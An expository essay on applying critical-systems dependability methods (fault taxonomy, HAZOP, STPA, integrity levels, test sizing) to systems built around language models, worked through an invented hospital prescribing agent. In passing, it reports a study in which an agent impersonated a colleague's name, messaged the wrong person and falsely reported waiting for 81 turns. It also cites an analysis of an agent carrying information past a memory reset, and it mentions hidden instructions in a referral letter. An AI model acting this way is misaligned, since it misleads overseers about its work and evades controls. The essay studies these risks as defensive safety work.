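# Applying the dependability principles of critical systems to systems that are mostly AI

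## What dependability engineering does, and what changes when a system is mostly AI

Dependability engineering deals with computer systems, such as flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, railway signalling and medical devices, whose failure can kill people or do other serious harm. Its practitioners build these systems to fail rarely, and before anyone relies on a system, they justify the belief that it will rarely fail.

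*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the field's vocabulary, defines dependability as the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a definition that is easier to check, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers safety, reliability (service stays correct), availability (service is ready when needed) and some related properties. Security is strictly a separate concept, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes it in dependability for convenience.

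Assurance provides the justification required by that definition. Assuring a system means justifying a claim that failures of a stated kind will stay below a stated rate, for example no more than one in a million uses. A system that works well is not assured unless someone can explain why it should continue to do so.

For most of the history of dependability engineering, the people who built a critical system could also explain how it worked. That is no longer true for a growing number of systems. In a mostly-AI system, learned models perform most of the functions, and the conventional software around them is little more than a wrapper. The central model is often a general-purpose one, such as a large language model (LLM), that its supplier didn't build for any particular application. Existing dependability methods assume knowledge of how a system works inside, so people who build or assess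 a mostly-AI system must find out which methods still work without that knowledge.

### Fault, error and failure

On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer for the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted automatically and did not load the temporary speed restrictions it was supposed to send to trains. The next morning, four trains ran without the restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where people had adequate warning only of trains travelling at 30 km/h or less, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). No accident followed. A display screen had shown the restrictions as loaded, according to Network Rail's summary under the same title. But a driver told the signaller that the speeds on his in-cab display did not take account of them, according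 to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018).

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the departure from required behaviour that may result. On the Cambrian line, the fault was whatever allowed the restart to finish without the data. The error was that the computer then held no restrictions while the screen showed that it did. The failure came in the morning, when the system gave trains a permitted speed that was too high.

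The distinction matters because the system was wrong internally for hours overnight before any train received a wrong speed. During that time, anyone who had compared the screen with the computer's actual data could easily have corrected the error. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system.

A failure of one component is also a fault for whatever depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which are models that act through external tools. When a tool server returns an error, a late result or a malformed one, the server has failed, and the agent that called it faces an external fault. Whether the agent also fails depends on how it responds.

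### Four states and the ways between them

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four states a system can be in: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. For example, a train that breaks down and comes to a halt has failed safely, while one that crashes has failed unsafely.

Railway engineers call a failure of signalling equipment that cannot endanger traffic a right-side failure (Electropedia, *right-side failure*, 2017). A wrong-side failure leaves traffic under a less restrictive condition than is appropriate (Electropedia, *wrong-side failure*, 2017). The Cambrian incident was a wrong-side failure by that definition, although nobody was harmed. This seems the right way to count, since otherwise luck would improve the safety record. In a protected wrong-side failure, which is milder, another part of the signalling system still gives acceptable protection (European Union Agency for Railways,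 *Protected wrong side failure*, 2023).

Each strategy for dependability works on a different passage between the states. The examples below apply them to a restart like the Cambrian one.

| Strategy | Passage between states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Prevents OK → error | Developers find and remove the defect, so every restart loads the restrictions |
| Fault tolerance | Error → OK | A check after the restart finds the list empty and reloads it |
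| Failure management | Error → safe failure → OK | Trains stop until staff restore the data |
| Resilience | Unsafe failure → OK | After a crash, the operator revises the signalling system |

Avižienis and colleagues divide the same work into fault prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. Forecasting means estimating how many faults remain and what effects they will have. It has no arrow in the four-state picture because it changes only what people know about the system.

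Engineers of critical systems rely first on fault avoidance, use fault tolerance mainly to handle hardware failures, and treat resilience as a last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order cannot hold for AI because fault avoidance requires a strong understanding of how a component works, which they consider infeasible at present for learned models. They therefore put more emphasis on fault tolerance. Many AI engineers focus on the model itself instead, and the two groups disagree about how much that can achieve. Resilience becomes important where society can accept some failures and learn from them, but it is not a solution where a single failure would be irreversible.

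However, a fault-tolerant system can return from the error state only if something recognises that the system is in it, which requires a clear statement of correct behaviour.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the bad state.

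That last result is weaker than it appears. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fault that an agent had successfully repaired would almost never be recorded. They also looked only at failed runs, and an LLM did the annotation. The 72% is more informative because it suggests that a dedicated checker could have found many of these errors.

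But finding them is different from the checking engineers are used to. An ordinary integrity check confirms that a stored item is intact. Wang and colleagues observe that in an agent an intact item can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. In one of their examples, an agent had to use a company chat system to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had a false belief about who had received the message, although no file was corrupt and no program had crashed.

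### The eight steps of traditional practice

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes, in eight simplified steps, how engineers traditionally state a system's correct behaviour clearly and establish grounds for believing that the system keeps to it. The main example is an autopilot.

1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work: the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the people who interact with it.
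2. System requirements. They state the effects that the system must have on that world, such as holding altitude within a certain range, and say nothing yet about how.
3. Hazard analysis. They search for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm; an aircraft that pitches down without a command is one.
4. Safety requirements. They set constraints and acceptable failure rates, and they ask for defence in depth, so that in a civil aircraft no single fault can bring about a catastrophic failure.
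5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard, and go round again when a remedy creates a new one, as a fire suppression system does if it can itself fail.
6. System specification. They now describe how the system is to work, and refer any further hazards they come across back to the systems engineers.
7. Implementation and verification. They build the system and establish that it satisfies the safety requirements, either beforehand, by analysis and testing, or while it runs, by means of monitors.
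8. Assurance case. They assemble the evidence and argument that all of this is sufficient. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, quotes a definition on which the case must show that the system is "adequately dependable for a given application in a given environment".

The second step and the sixth are easy to confuse. Requirements are about the world outside the system, while a specification is about the mechanism. For example, "The aircraft stays within 100 feet of the selected altitude" would be a requirement, and the rule the autopilot uses to turn a sensor reading into an elevator movement would be part of the specification.

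Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7), even though the methods in use are elementary ones like code review and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation (step 5), and often through it to earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after its designers failed to deal with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. They cite no survey to support the claim, and it concerns one unusually disciplined industry. But if it is even roughly right, aviation has more or less learned how to build what the specification describes, and its remaining difficulty is working out what the specification should achieve.

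A mostly-AI system keeps the old trouble and reopens the solved problem.

### How much of the system is AI

Two separate properties of modern AI interfere with the eight steps. First, engineers train a model instead of designing its behaviour, so nobody can write down how it produces a given output. This affects the specification and its verification (steps 6 and 7). Second, the supplier of a general-purpose model cannot describe its environment, list its hazards or validate its requirements (steps 1 to 5), because these depend on an application that somebody else will choose later.

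A system can have one of these problems without the other, so the amount and kind of AI in it matter a great deal. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a short position paper (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), arranges systems along a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything" and describes four points on it. Comparing these points with the eight steps shows that the difficulty spreads to more steps as AI does more.

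In the systems closest to conventional ones, the AI only handles perception. A self-driving car, for example, combines a great deal of conventional engineering with a learned component that recognises what is on the road. Its environment may be messy but is of a known kind, so engineers can state requirements and look for hazards much as they always have. They get stuck when specifying the perception component. No document explains how the network tells a pedestrian from a shadow, so engineers have nothing to verify the implementation against. The remedy is to treat the component as an untrusted black box and add a guard, a component outside the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions at runtime and can block or replace them. However, a guard that needs to see the road will probably need AI as well.

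The next category is systems that use AI for one specific purpose, such as logistics. The opaque part is larger, and steps 6 and 7 are hard for more of the system. But because the purpose is fixed, engineers can still do the early steps: working out what harm the system could do, how bad it would be, and therefore how dependable the system has to be.

The early steps become harder when the system is a thin wrapper around a model, often an LLM that someone else built. The application still has a purpose, so the organisation that deploys it can carry out steps 1 to 5, but it must do so alone and add the general failings of language models to the hazards of its own task. Steps 6 and 7 now apply to almost nothing the system does. Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that, because the model is central to the system, people expect to put the protections inside it, by training or prompting, whereas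 in the self-driving car they would have put them outside. External checks now tend to need more AI, although conventional software can check some outputs that only AI can produce.

The far end of the range is a general model with prompts and perhaps tools, used for programming, correspondence, research or anything else a person does at a computer. Every step from the first to the seventh is difficult for such a system. Even the second breaks down, because nobody can say in advance what a correct answer to an arbitrary request looks like, though people may recognise one when they see it. Without requirements, there is little for a hazard analysis to work on. Some hazards also arise when the system does as it was told, such as when it competently helps a malicious user find weaknesses in other people's computers.

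The assurance case (step 8) can be no better than what the other seven steps supply. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the available evidence for a learned component comes from black-box methods, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and that these give very low confidence. A case for a mostly-AI system must therefore get much of its strength from how the parts around the model are arranged. Suppliers of general models have no application to analyse, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they take some representative applications through the whole process. Suppliers might also ask which general claims about a model would most help the people who build on it.

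### "Safe" and "trustworthy"

Critical systems engineers and AI developers use the same words in different senses. In critical systems, safety concerns harm that the system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns harm to the system from outside. AI developers use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms, and often for the required property as a whole. A supplier that calls a model safe may mean that the model refuses to help with weapons. A railway engineer would expect the word to refer to a particular system in a particular place, and the supplier of a general model can say nothing about such a system.

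"Trustworthy" is used in two senses. Avižienis and colleagues concluded that trustworthiness was essentially equivalent to dependability. Bloomfield and Rushby say that in AI the word has come to mean the methods for making the model itself behave well. They use this second sense when they contrast a "trustworthiness perspective", in which assurance is claimed for the model, with their own "dependability perspective", in which the aim is to need as little trust in the model as possible.

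These differences can hide gaps. In *此安全非彼安全*, a paper about a Chinese word that means both safety and security, Zhao (2026) imagines a self-driving car whose assurance case claims that every identified hazard has a mitigation. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and alters the car's perception thresholds, so a security threat defeats a safety claim. Zhao argues that reviewers with only one word for both might check the hazard list thoroughly and never ask about the updates. Using "safety" as an umbrella term in English can lead to the same oversight.

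### A hospital agent

An invented case, with made-up figures, will make the methods easier to compare. A hospital buys access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to build an agent that drafts prescriptions.

The agent drafts 1,000,000 prescriptions a year, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. That is 1,000 dangerous drafts a year, or nearly three a day. The hospital will tolerate one dangerous prescription a year reaching a patient, or 1 in 1,000,000 drafts, so the model produces dangerous drafts a thousand times too often. A conventional dose checker screens the drafts and misses 1 in 100 dangerous ones, and a pharmacist misses 1 in 10. The checker would let through 10 of the 1,000 dangerous drafts, and the pharmacist would let through 1 of those 10, which meets the target exactly. This calculation holds only if the dangerous drafts that get past the checker are no harder for the pharmacist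 to spot than the others.

On the scale of AI content, this system is a thin wrapper around a general model, so some of the eight steps can be done and others cannot. The hospital knows its wards, patients and medicines, so it can describe the environment and look for hazards, which the supplier could not have done. But neither the hospital nor the supplier can produce a specification that explains why the model writes one dose rather than another.

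A dangerous draft is a failure of the model, but it is only an error within the hospital's prescribing service, because the checker or the pharmacist may still correct it. The service fails when the uncorrected prescription reaches a patient. If the checker blocks a draft and a doctor writes the prescription by hand, the drafting agent has failed safely. If the hospital counts the doctor as part of the prescribing service, the service has also tolerated a fault.

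## Drawing the system boundary and finding the hazards

The hospital agent can hurt people only in the hospital. A draft with ten times the right dose is harmless on the supplier's server, and the harm it does on a ward depends on the patient, the pharmacist's workload and whether a nurse questions the dose. Engineers of critical systems therefore treat safety as a property of a system in its environment. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane.

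AI developers mostly measure the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that good scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but describe only one component of the system. A component can score well inside a system that harms people.

### What a narrow boundary leaves out

Before looking for hazards, analysts decide what belongs to the system. If the hospital drew the boundary around the model alone, it would study little besides wrong drafts. A wider boundary includes the patient record the agent reads, the dose checker, the pharmacists, the doctors who gradually stop rereading drafts, and the supplier, who can change the model overnight. Bloomfield and Rushby list the distribution of updates as a hazard of AI services and mention the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update disabled computers around the world. They also observe that a system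 that handles natural language becomes more deeply involved in people's work than its designers may expect. For example, doctors who can type anything to a prescribing agent will soon use it for other tasks too.

A wide boundary matters most for accidents in which every component works. Suppose the record holds a patient's weight from an admission two years ago, and she has since lost 20 kg. The agent calculates the right dose for the recorded weight. The checker checks the dose against the same weight and passes it, so the pharmacist sees a draft that has already passed a check. The patient gets an overdose even though each piece of software has met its specification. The checker's miss rate of 1 in 100 doesn't apply here, because it will miss every error of this kind.

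In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow made the classic argument that unforeseen combinations of failures are inevitable in a system with many hidden interactions and little slack between one event and the next, and that safety devices sometimes contribute to them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson showed that an accident can happen without any component failing. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but they concentrate on component failures because current AI components fail so often. The hospital has to deal with hazardous interactions as well as component failures, which already include the 1,000 dangerous drafts its model produces each year.

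### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aeroplane was flying at too steep an angle to the air, so one faulty sensor could drive a healthy aircraft towards the ground. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore blame the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them rather than the code. Checking the code more thoroughly against its specification would not have helped, because the specification included no adequate protection against a faulty sensor.

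Kroll and colleagues also explain how the gap got through review. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Kroll and colleagues attribute the suppression of safety work to business pressure.

A hospital could easily accept the same argument. If a supplier reports that its model drafted prescriptions safely at another hospital, the hospital should ask what surrounded the model there. Perhaps pharmacists caught the model's errors as they retyped every prescription.

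### HAZOP: going through the outputs

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the process industries. A team goes through the design one flow at a time and applies a fixed list of guide words to each, asking what happens if the output is late, wrong or absent. For each possible deviation, the team asks what might cause it, what would follow and what already protects against it. The team then records an action or a reason for taking none.

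Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI needs extra guide words, such as "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". Applying both sets of guide words to the hospital agent's drafts gives the following.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late | An urgent antibiotic draft arrives after an hour | Infection worsens while staff assume the order is in hand |
| Wrong | The dose is ten times too high | Overdose, if both checks miss it |
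| Absent | A rewritten discharge list omits one of five medicines | The patient stops a medicine nobody meant to stop |
| False | The draft states "no known allergies", though nobody asked | The pharmacist relies on an invented fact |
| Biased | Some groups of patients get weaker pain relief | Undertreatment, with every dose inside the limits |
| Offensive | A note to the patient insults his drinking | He stops taking the treatment |

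The dose checker helps with only one row. It can't test the dose of a medicine that is missing from the list, and it lets through a dose that is legal but unfairly low. Its 1-in-100 miss rate therefore measures only part of what "a dangerous draft" covers.

The results of a HAZOP depend heavily on who takes part and which guide words they use. The method also examines one deviation at a time, so a team could complete the table above without noticing that the agent and the checker share a weight field.

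### STPA: going through the controls

Leveson's STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the idea that accidents come from inadequate control. Analysts map who or what gives instructions to whom, then look for instructions that could be dangerous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages, which the hospital could follow like this.

1. Losses and hazards. The hospital lists what it cannot accept: medicine injures a patient, or a patient goes without treatment. A hazard is a state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as a dangerous prescription being live on the ward. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: no dangerous prescription may be live on the ward.
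2. Control structure. A doctor instructs the agent, the agent submits a draft, the checker blocks or passes it, a pharmacist releases or rejects it, and a nurse gives the medicine. Managers control how many drafts each pharmacist handles. Information should flow back the other way, from blood tests and nurses' observations.
3. Unsafe control actions. For every instruction, analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time.
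4. Loss scenarios. They work out why each unsafe action might occur.

For example, a pharmacist might fail to release an antibiotic that a patient needs, or release a drug the patient is allergic to. She might release a draft prescription that the agent then edits. Or her release might stay in force for a seven-day course even though the patient's kidneys fail on the second day.

The fourth stage is to work out why a competent pharmacist would release a dangerous draft. One reason is that pharmacists rarely see one. By the hospital's figures, the agent writes about 2,700 drafts a day and the checker lets 10 dangerous ones through in a year, so the pharmacists meet one roughly every five weeks. People who find nothing wrong for weeks may stop looking carefully. A second reason is that the pharmacist may be reading the agent's summary of the record, so a fact the agent invented would mislead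 her too.

### Five requirements that can be checked

A safety requirement limits harm and should be specific enough to test. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example from automated driving. "Get into the correct lane for the next turn" is an ordinary system requirement. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

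The two analyses of the hospital agent lead to requirements like these:

1. The ward system accepts a prescription only if the checker and a pharmacist have both released that exact text, and any later edit cancels both releases.
2. Where a dose depends on weight, no draft goes forward unless staff have weighed the patient in the past seven days.
3. The pharmacist's screen shows allergies, weight and kidney results directly from the patient record, next to anything the agent says about them.
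4. If an urgent order has no released prescription after 15 minutes, for whatever reason, the system alerts a doctor, who writes it by hand.
5. When the agent rewrites a medicine list, conventional software compares the old and new lists, and a pharmacist confirms every omission.

Clinicians would have to choose the seven days and the 15 minutes, but testers can try to break each rule without knowing how the model works. Pain relief could still be biased even if the system met all five rules, because the bias shows only when somebody compares many patients. The hospital would therefore need a further requirement to make that comparison regularly.

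In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) value requirements derived from STPA because each traces back to a loss that somebody refused to accept and states what control is needed without dictating how to achieve it. The hospital could meet the second requirement with a software block, bed scales or a new routine for nurses.

### What Jatho and colleagues found

Jatho and colleagues tested STPA on two American uses of machine learning. They had no direct access to the vendors' systems and datasets, so they analysed notional versions built from manuals, patents, legal documents and earlier research.

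The first system scores patients for their risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when they prescribe or dispense. The stated goal is to reduce opioid addiction and overdose deaths, but the score is built to reduce diversion, meaning illegal distribution or use that the prescriber did not intend. As states adopted these programmes, diversion and opioid prescribing fell while the overdose death rate rose. Those trends can't show that the scores caused deaths, but the control structure suggests one way they could. Doctors receive ratings based on all their patients, so they have a reason to refuse a patient who needs the drug, and that patient may turn to a more dangerous source.

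Error rates make this worse. Jatho and colleagues cite Kilby's research on models built from similar data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and these made up only 37% of the patients the score was meant to find.

For face recognition in criminal investigations, the team listed 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. It treated the developers as controllers too, so failing to define a measure of social harm counted as an unsafe control action. In one scenario, the software matches an innocent person who resembles a photograph, an unaware witness confirms the match, and police obtain an arrest warrant. The team calculated that a system with 99.9% accuracy, used once on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 people.

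Bloomfield and Rushby describe these hazards as previously unrecognised, but Jatho and colleagues say that earlier researchers had already found the mismatch between score and goal, and that the failures of face recognition are well known. They claim only that STPA revealed the mismatch in its first steps, whereas the original discovery took substantial research. That is useful, but the team may have known the answer beforehand, and no comparison group used another method. The team also included an STPA expert, and the researchers concede that the results depend more on the experts present than in a conventional analysis.

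### Malfunction, misuse and harm from correct operation

The drug-monitoring score could harm patients while doing exactly what its designers intended. Khlaaf thinks AI developers tend to overlook this kind of harm because they consider a system safe if it does what they intended. She treats alignment with human values as one more system requirement, and says safety engineers must still ask what harm could follow when the system meets it. She argues that even specifications intended to avoid harm have consequences nobody has explored, so the risk assessment is necessary.

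In the hospital, a tenfold overdose is a malfunction. An employee who invents a patient in severe pain to obtain opioids would be misusing the system, even if the agent drafts a correct prescription for the patient described. Correct operation might cause harm if drafting became so easy that doctors prescribed more medicines than patients needed, even though each prescription was defensible by itself.

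Hazards should be sorted this way because they need different remedies. Better drafts and better checks reduce malfunctions, but they do not stop the employee. To do that, the hospital needs identity checks and a search for unusual patterns of requests. To address overprescribing, the hospital has to change what it asks the agent to do, or decide not to use it for some decisions.

### STPA on language-model agents

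Two recent studies apply STPA to systems built around language models. Mylius analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak its code. The unsafe actions listed included using local files to carry information past a memory reset. The hospital agent could do something similar without hostile intent if it wrote a guess into a patient's notes and later read it back as a fact.

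*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in the second analysis included the model, the software that validates its answers, the release gate for reports, and the engineer on call. The hazards included a model call that nobody logged, two documents silently attributed to different model versions, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis. The researchers turned their findings into 29 principles and linked each to a point in the code that enforces it.

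The researchers found these hazards with STPA's four ordinary questions about control actions, despite the paper's claim that classical STPA never raises them. The difference was that they drew the system boundary to include the analysis tool itself. Most of the listed faults also lie in conventional software around the model, where engineers know how to fix them.

Both studies show that analysts can apply the method to such systems. They give less evidence on whether it finds more than a good team would find without it. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability as evidence of the method's value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimated in hindsight that discovering them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

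### When nobody knows what the model will be used for

The supplier of the model has no wards to analyse, so it needs some other way to limit the problem.

One way to find hazards is to analyse representative applications, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They criticise public safety commitments for concentrating on worst cases, such as hostile users and catastrophic consequences, without explaining how those cases were chosen. They note that studies of healthcare, law and education identify very different hazards, and that a minor risk may become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale. A supplier that analysed prescribing, for example, might find that invented statements about allergies matter greatly. It could then measure how often the model produces them, which would help every hospital that buys the model.

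Suppliers and hospitals can also adopt the nuclear industry's practice of defining a design basis. Engineers cannot analyse every possible event, so they agree on the worst credible ones, such as the heaviest projectile that might hit the reactor building or the largest tsunami. The plant has to withstand those events and, by implication, anything milder. The security equivalent is a design-basis threat. For the hospital, the design basis might include a night without access to patient records, a merger of two patients' files, an unannounced change of model, and a referral letter with hidden instructions to the agent.

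The method works well for a tsunami because a wall that stops a ten-metre wave also stops a five-metre one. Language inputs can't be ranked by size in this way, and an agent that ignores an obvious malicious instruction may obey a subtle one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may be difficult to list enough events to cover AI applications adequately.

A narrower permitted use is easier to defend. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a car may be fit for a motorway in clear weather but unfit for city streets. Khlaaf proposes defining such domains for general-purpose models by application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities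 already work this way, approving particular aircraft designs and having no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

The hospital might restrict its agent to adult inpatients and 200 common medicines, and exclude chemotherapy. Conventional software can enforce those limits because age and drug name are fields in a record. A limit such as "no unusual cases" would be much weaker, because recognising an unusual case may take another model. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that users adapt to a system and find unintended uses for it, so the hospital also needs to know what doctors actually ask the agent to do.

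### Using AI to find the hazards

Hazard analysis is slow and needs scarce experts, so engineers have begun to give it to language models. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects studies of how well the models do it. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP and found that 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's hazard-analysis responses. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA. These studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may well do better.

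Siddique's main argument concerns hazards that nobody lists. An engineer who starts from an AI-written analysis tends to think within its categories, spends most of the time checking what is there, and doubts any hazard the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes then shorten the schedule. Siddique calls the combined effect the competence shadow and models it with a formula. For one reviewer, the share of all hazards found is

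*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

where *a* is the share the AI finds, *h* is the share the engineer would find alone, and *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives. Siddique sets *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85. Four factors, one for each effect, give *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The result is 68%, worse than the 85% the engineer would have found without help.

Siddique states that every number in that calculation is illustrative. Nobody has measured the four factors in safety engineering. The formula also counts only hazards found and ignores time wasted on false ones, while Qi and colleagues measured the share of the AI's suggestions that were valid, so their 19% to 37% can't be used as *a*. Siddique's paper also mistakenly gives 0.74 as the value of *a* at which AI help stops doing harm, but its formula gives about 0.84.

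Siddique also compares ways for engineers and an AI to work together. If three engineers and an AI work separately and then combine their lists, the model gives 88%. The two extra engineers account for most of this result, since removing the AI from the formula lowers it by less than a quarter of a percentage point. If one engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing, the figure is 90%.

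The best measured support for the anchoring argument comes from outside safety engineering. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish how large the anchoring effect is. Whatever its size, the hospital's doctors, nurses and pharmacists can take the sensible and easy precaution of writing their own list of hazards before anyone consults a model, and then asking the model what they have missed.

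## Setting a tolerable failure rate and finding what tests can show

The hospital also needs to know how rare each hazard on the list must be. Nobody can promise that a dangerous prescription will never reach a patient, so engineers choose a tolerable failure rate and then look for evidence that the system meets it. Testing provides some of that evidence, but stricter targets require more tests, and the strictest require more than anyone could finish.

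### From harm to a number

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so for a harm of a given severity, limiting the risk means limiting how often the harm happens. To turn that limit into a rate per use, they also need to know how often people use the system. This is how the hospital's limit of one dangerous prescription a year became a target of 1 in 1,000,000 drafts. If a hundred such hospitals used the agent and the country would tolerate only one dangerous prescription a year across all of them, the target would be 1 in 100,000,000 drafts.

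The best-known target comes from aviation. A catastrophic failure, one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the tolerable rate from the hours a modern type flies. It makes between 100 million and a billion flights, which last about 90 minutes on average. That is up to 1.5 billion hours, so the tolerable rate is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

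It is harder to say what failure rate society tolerates for cars. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, a little over 10 for every billion miles. Self-driving cars that were ten times safer would kill about one person per billion miles. But Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that was nowhere near good enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he believed that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a target about as strict as aviation's or stricter, though most of the increase beyond ten times rests on a guess about public reaction.

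Engineers have several rules for making such judgements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests requiring a learned system to be at least as safe overall as the people or conventional system it replaces. The hospital could apply this rule only if it knew how many dangerous prescriptions already reach its patients.

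A numerical target may also be too easy to meet. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a warning about a risk so small that nobody has warned operators of it before. Even an unreliable warning would be an improvement, so almost any system would meet the target. They therefore want developers to also reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

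Engineers then divide the target among the components. Given the miss rates of the hospital's checker and pharmacist, the model's target is one dangerous draft in 1,000, assuming those misses are independent.

### Integrity levels

Standards sort systems into levels so that developers do more work where failure would be worse. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Separate guidance on aircraft systems specifies how rare each effect must be.

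| DO-178C level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate of that effect per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000, for reference only |
| E | None | No limit |

DO-178C lists objectives for software developers to meet, 71 at level A and 26 at level D, and assigns no failure rate to the software itself. Meeting all 71 is a reason to expect very few faults, but it doesn't measure whether the software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

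IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels and does give them numbers.

| IEC 61508 level | Failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
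| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The hospital's target of 1 in 1,000,000 looks stricter than level 4 only because it is a rate per draft. The service runs all year, so the right-hand column, which gives rates per hour, applies. The target allows one failure a year, or about one in 8,800 hours, which is more than ten times too frequent even for level 1.

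Kläs and colleagues explain why the standards set these numbers for a whole safety function and not for its software. Hardware wears out at random, whereas software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive, so it makes sense to ask how likely the next one is to trigger a fault. Kläs and colleagues recommend such a target for learned components in particular, because these very likely still contain some faults. Language models often add randomness of their own, so one may draft the right dose for a patient on one attempt and the wrong dose on the next.

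### How many tests are enough

Suppose the chance of a dangerous draft is *p*, and that the drafts in a test are independent of each other. The chance that *n* drafts in a row are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a target at 95% confidence, testers make *n* large enough that a system exactly at the target rate would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p*

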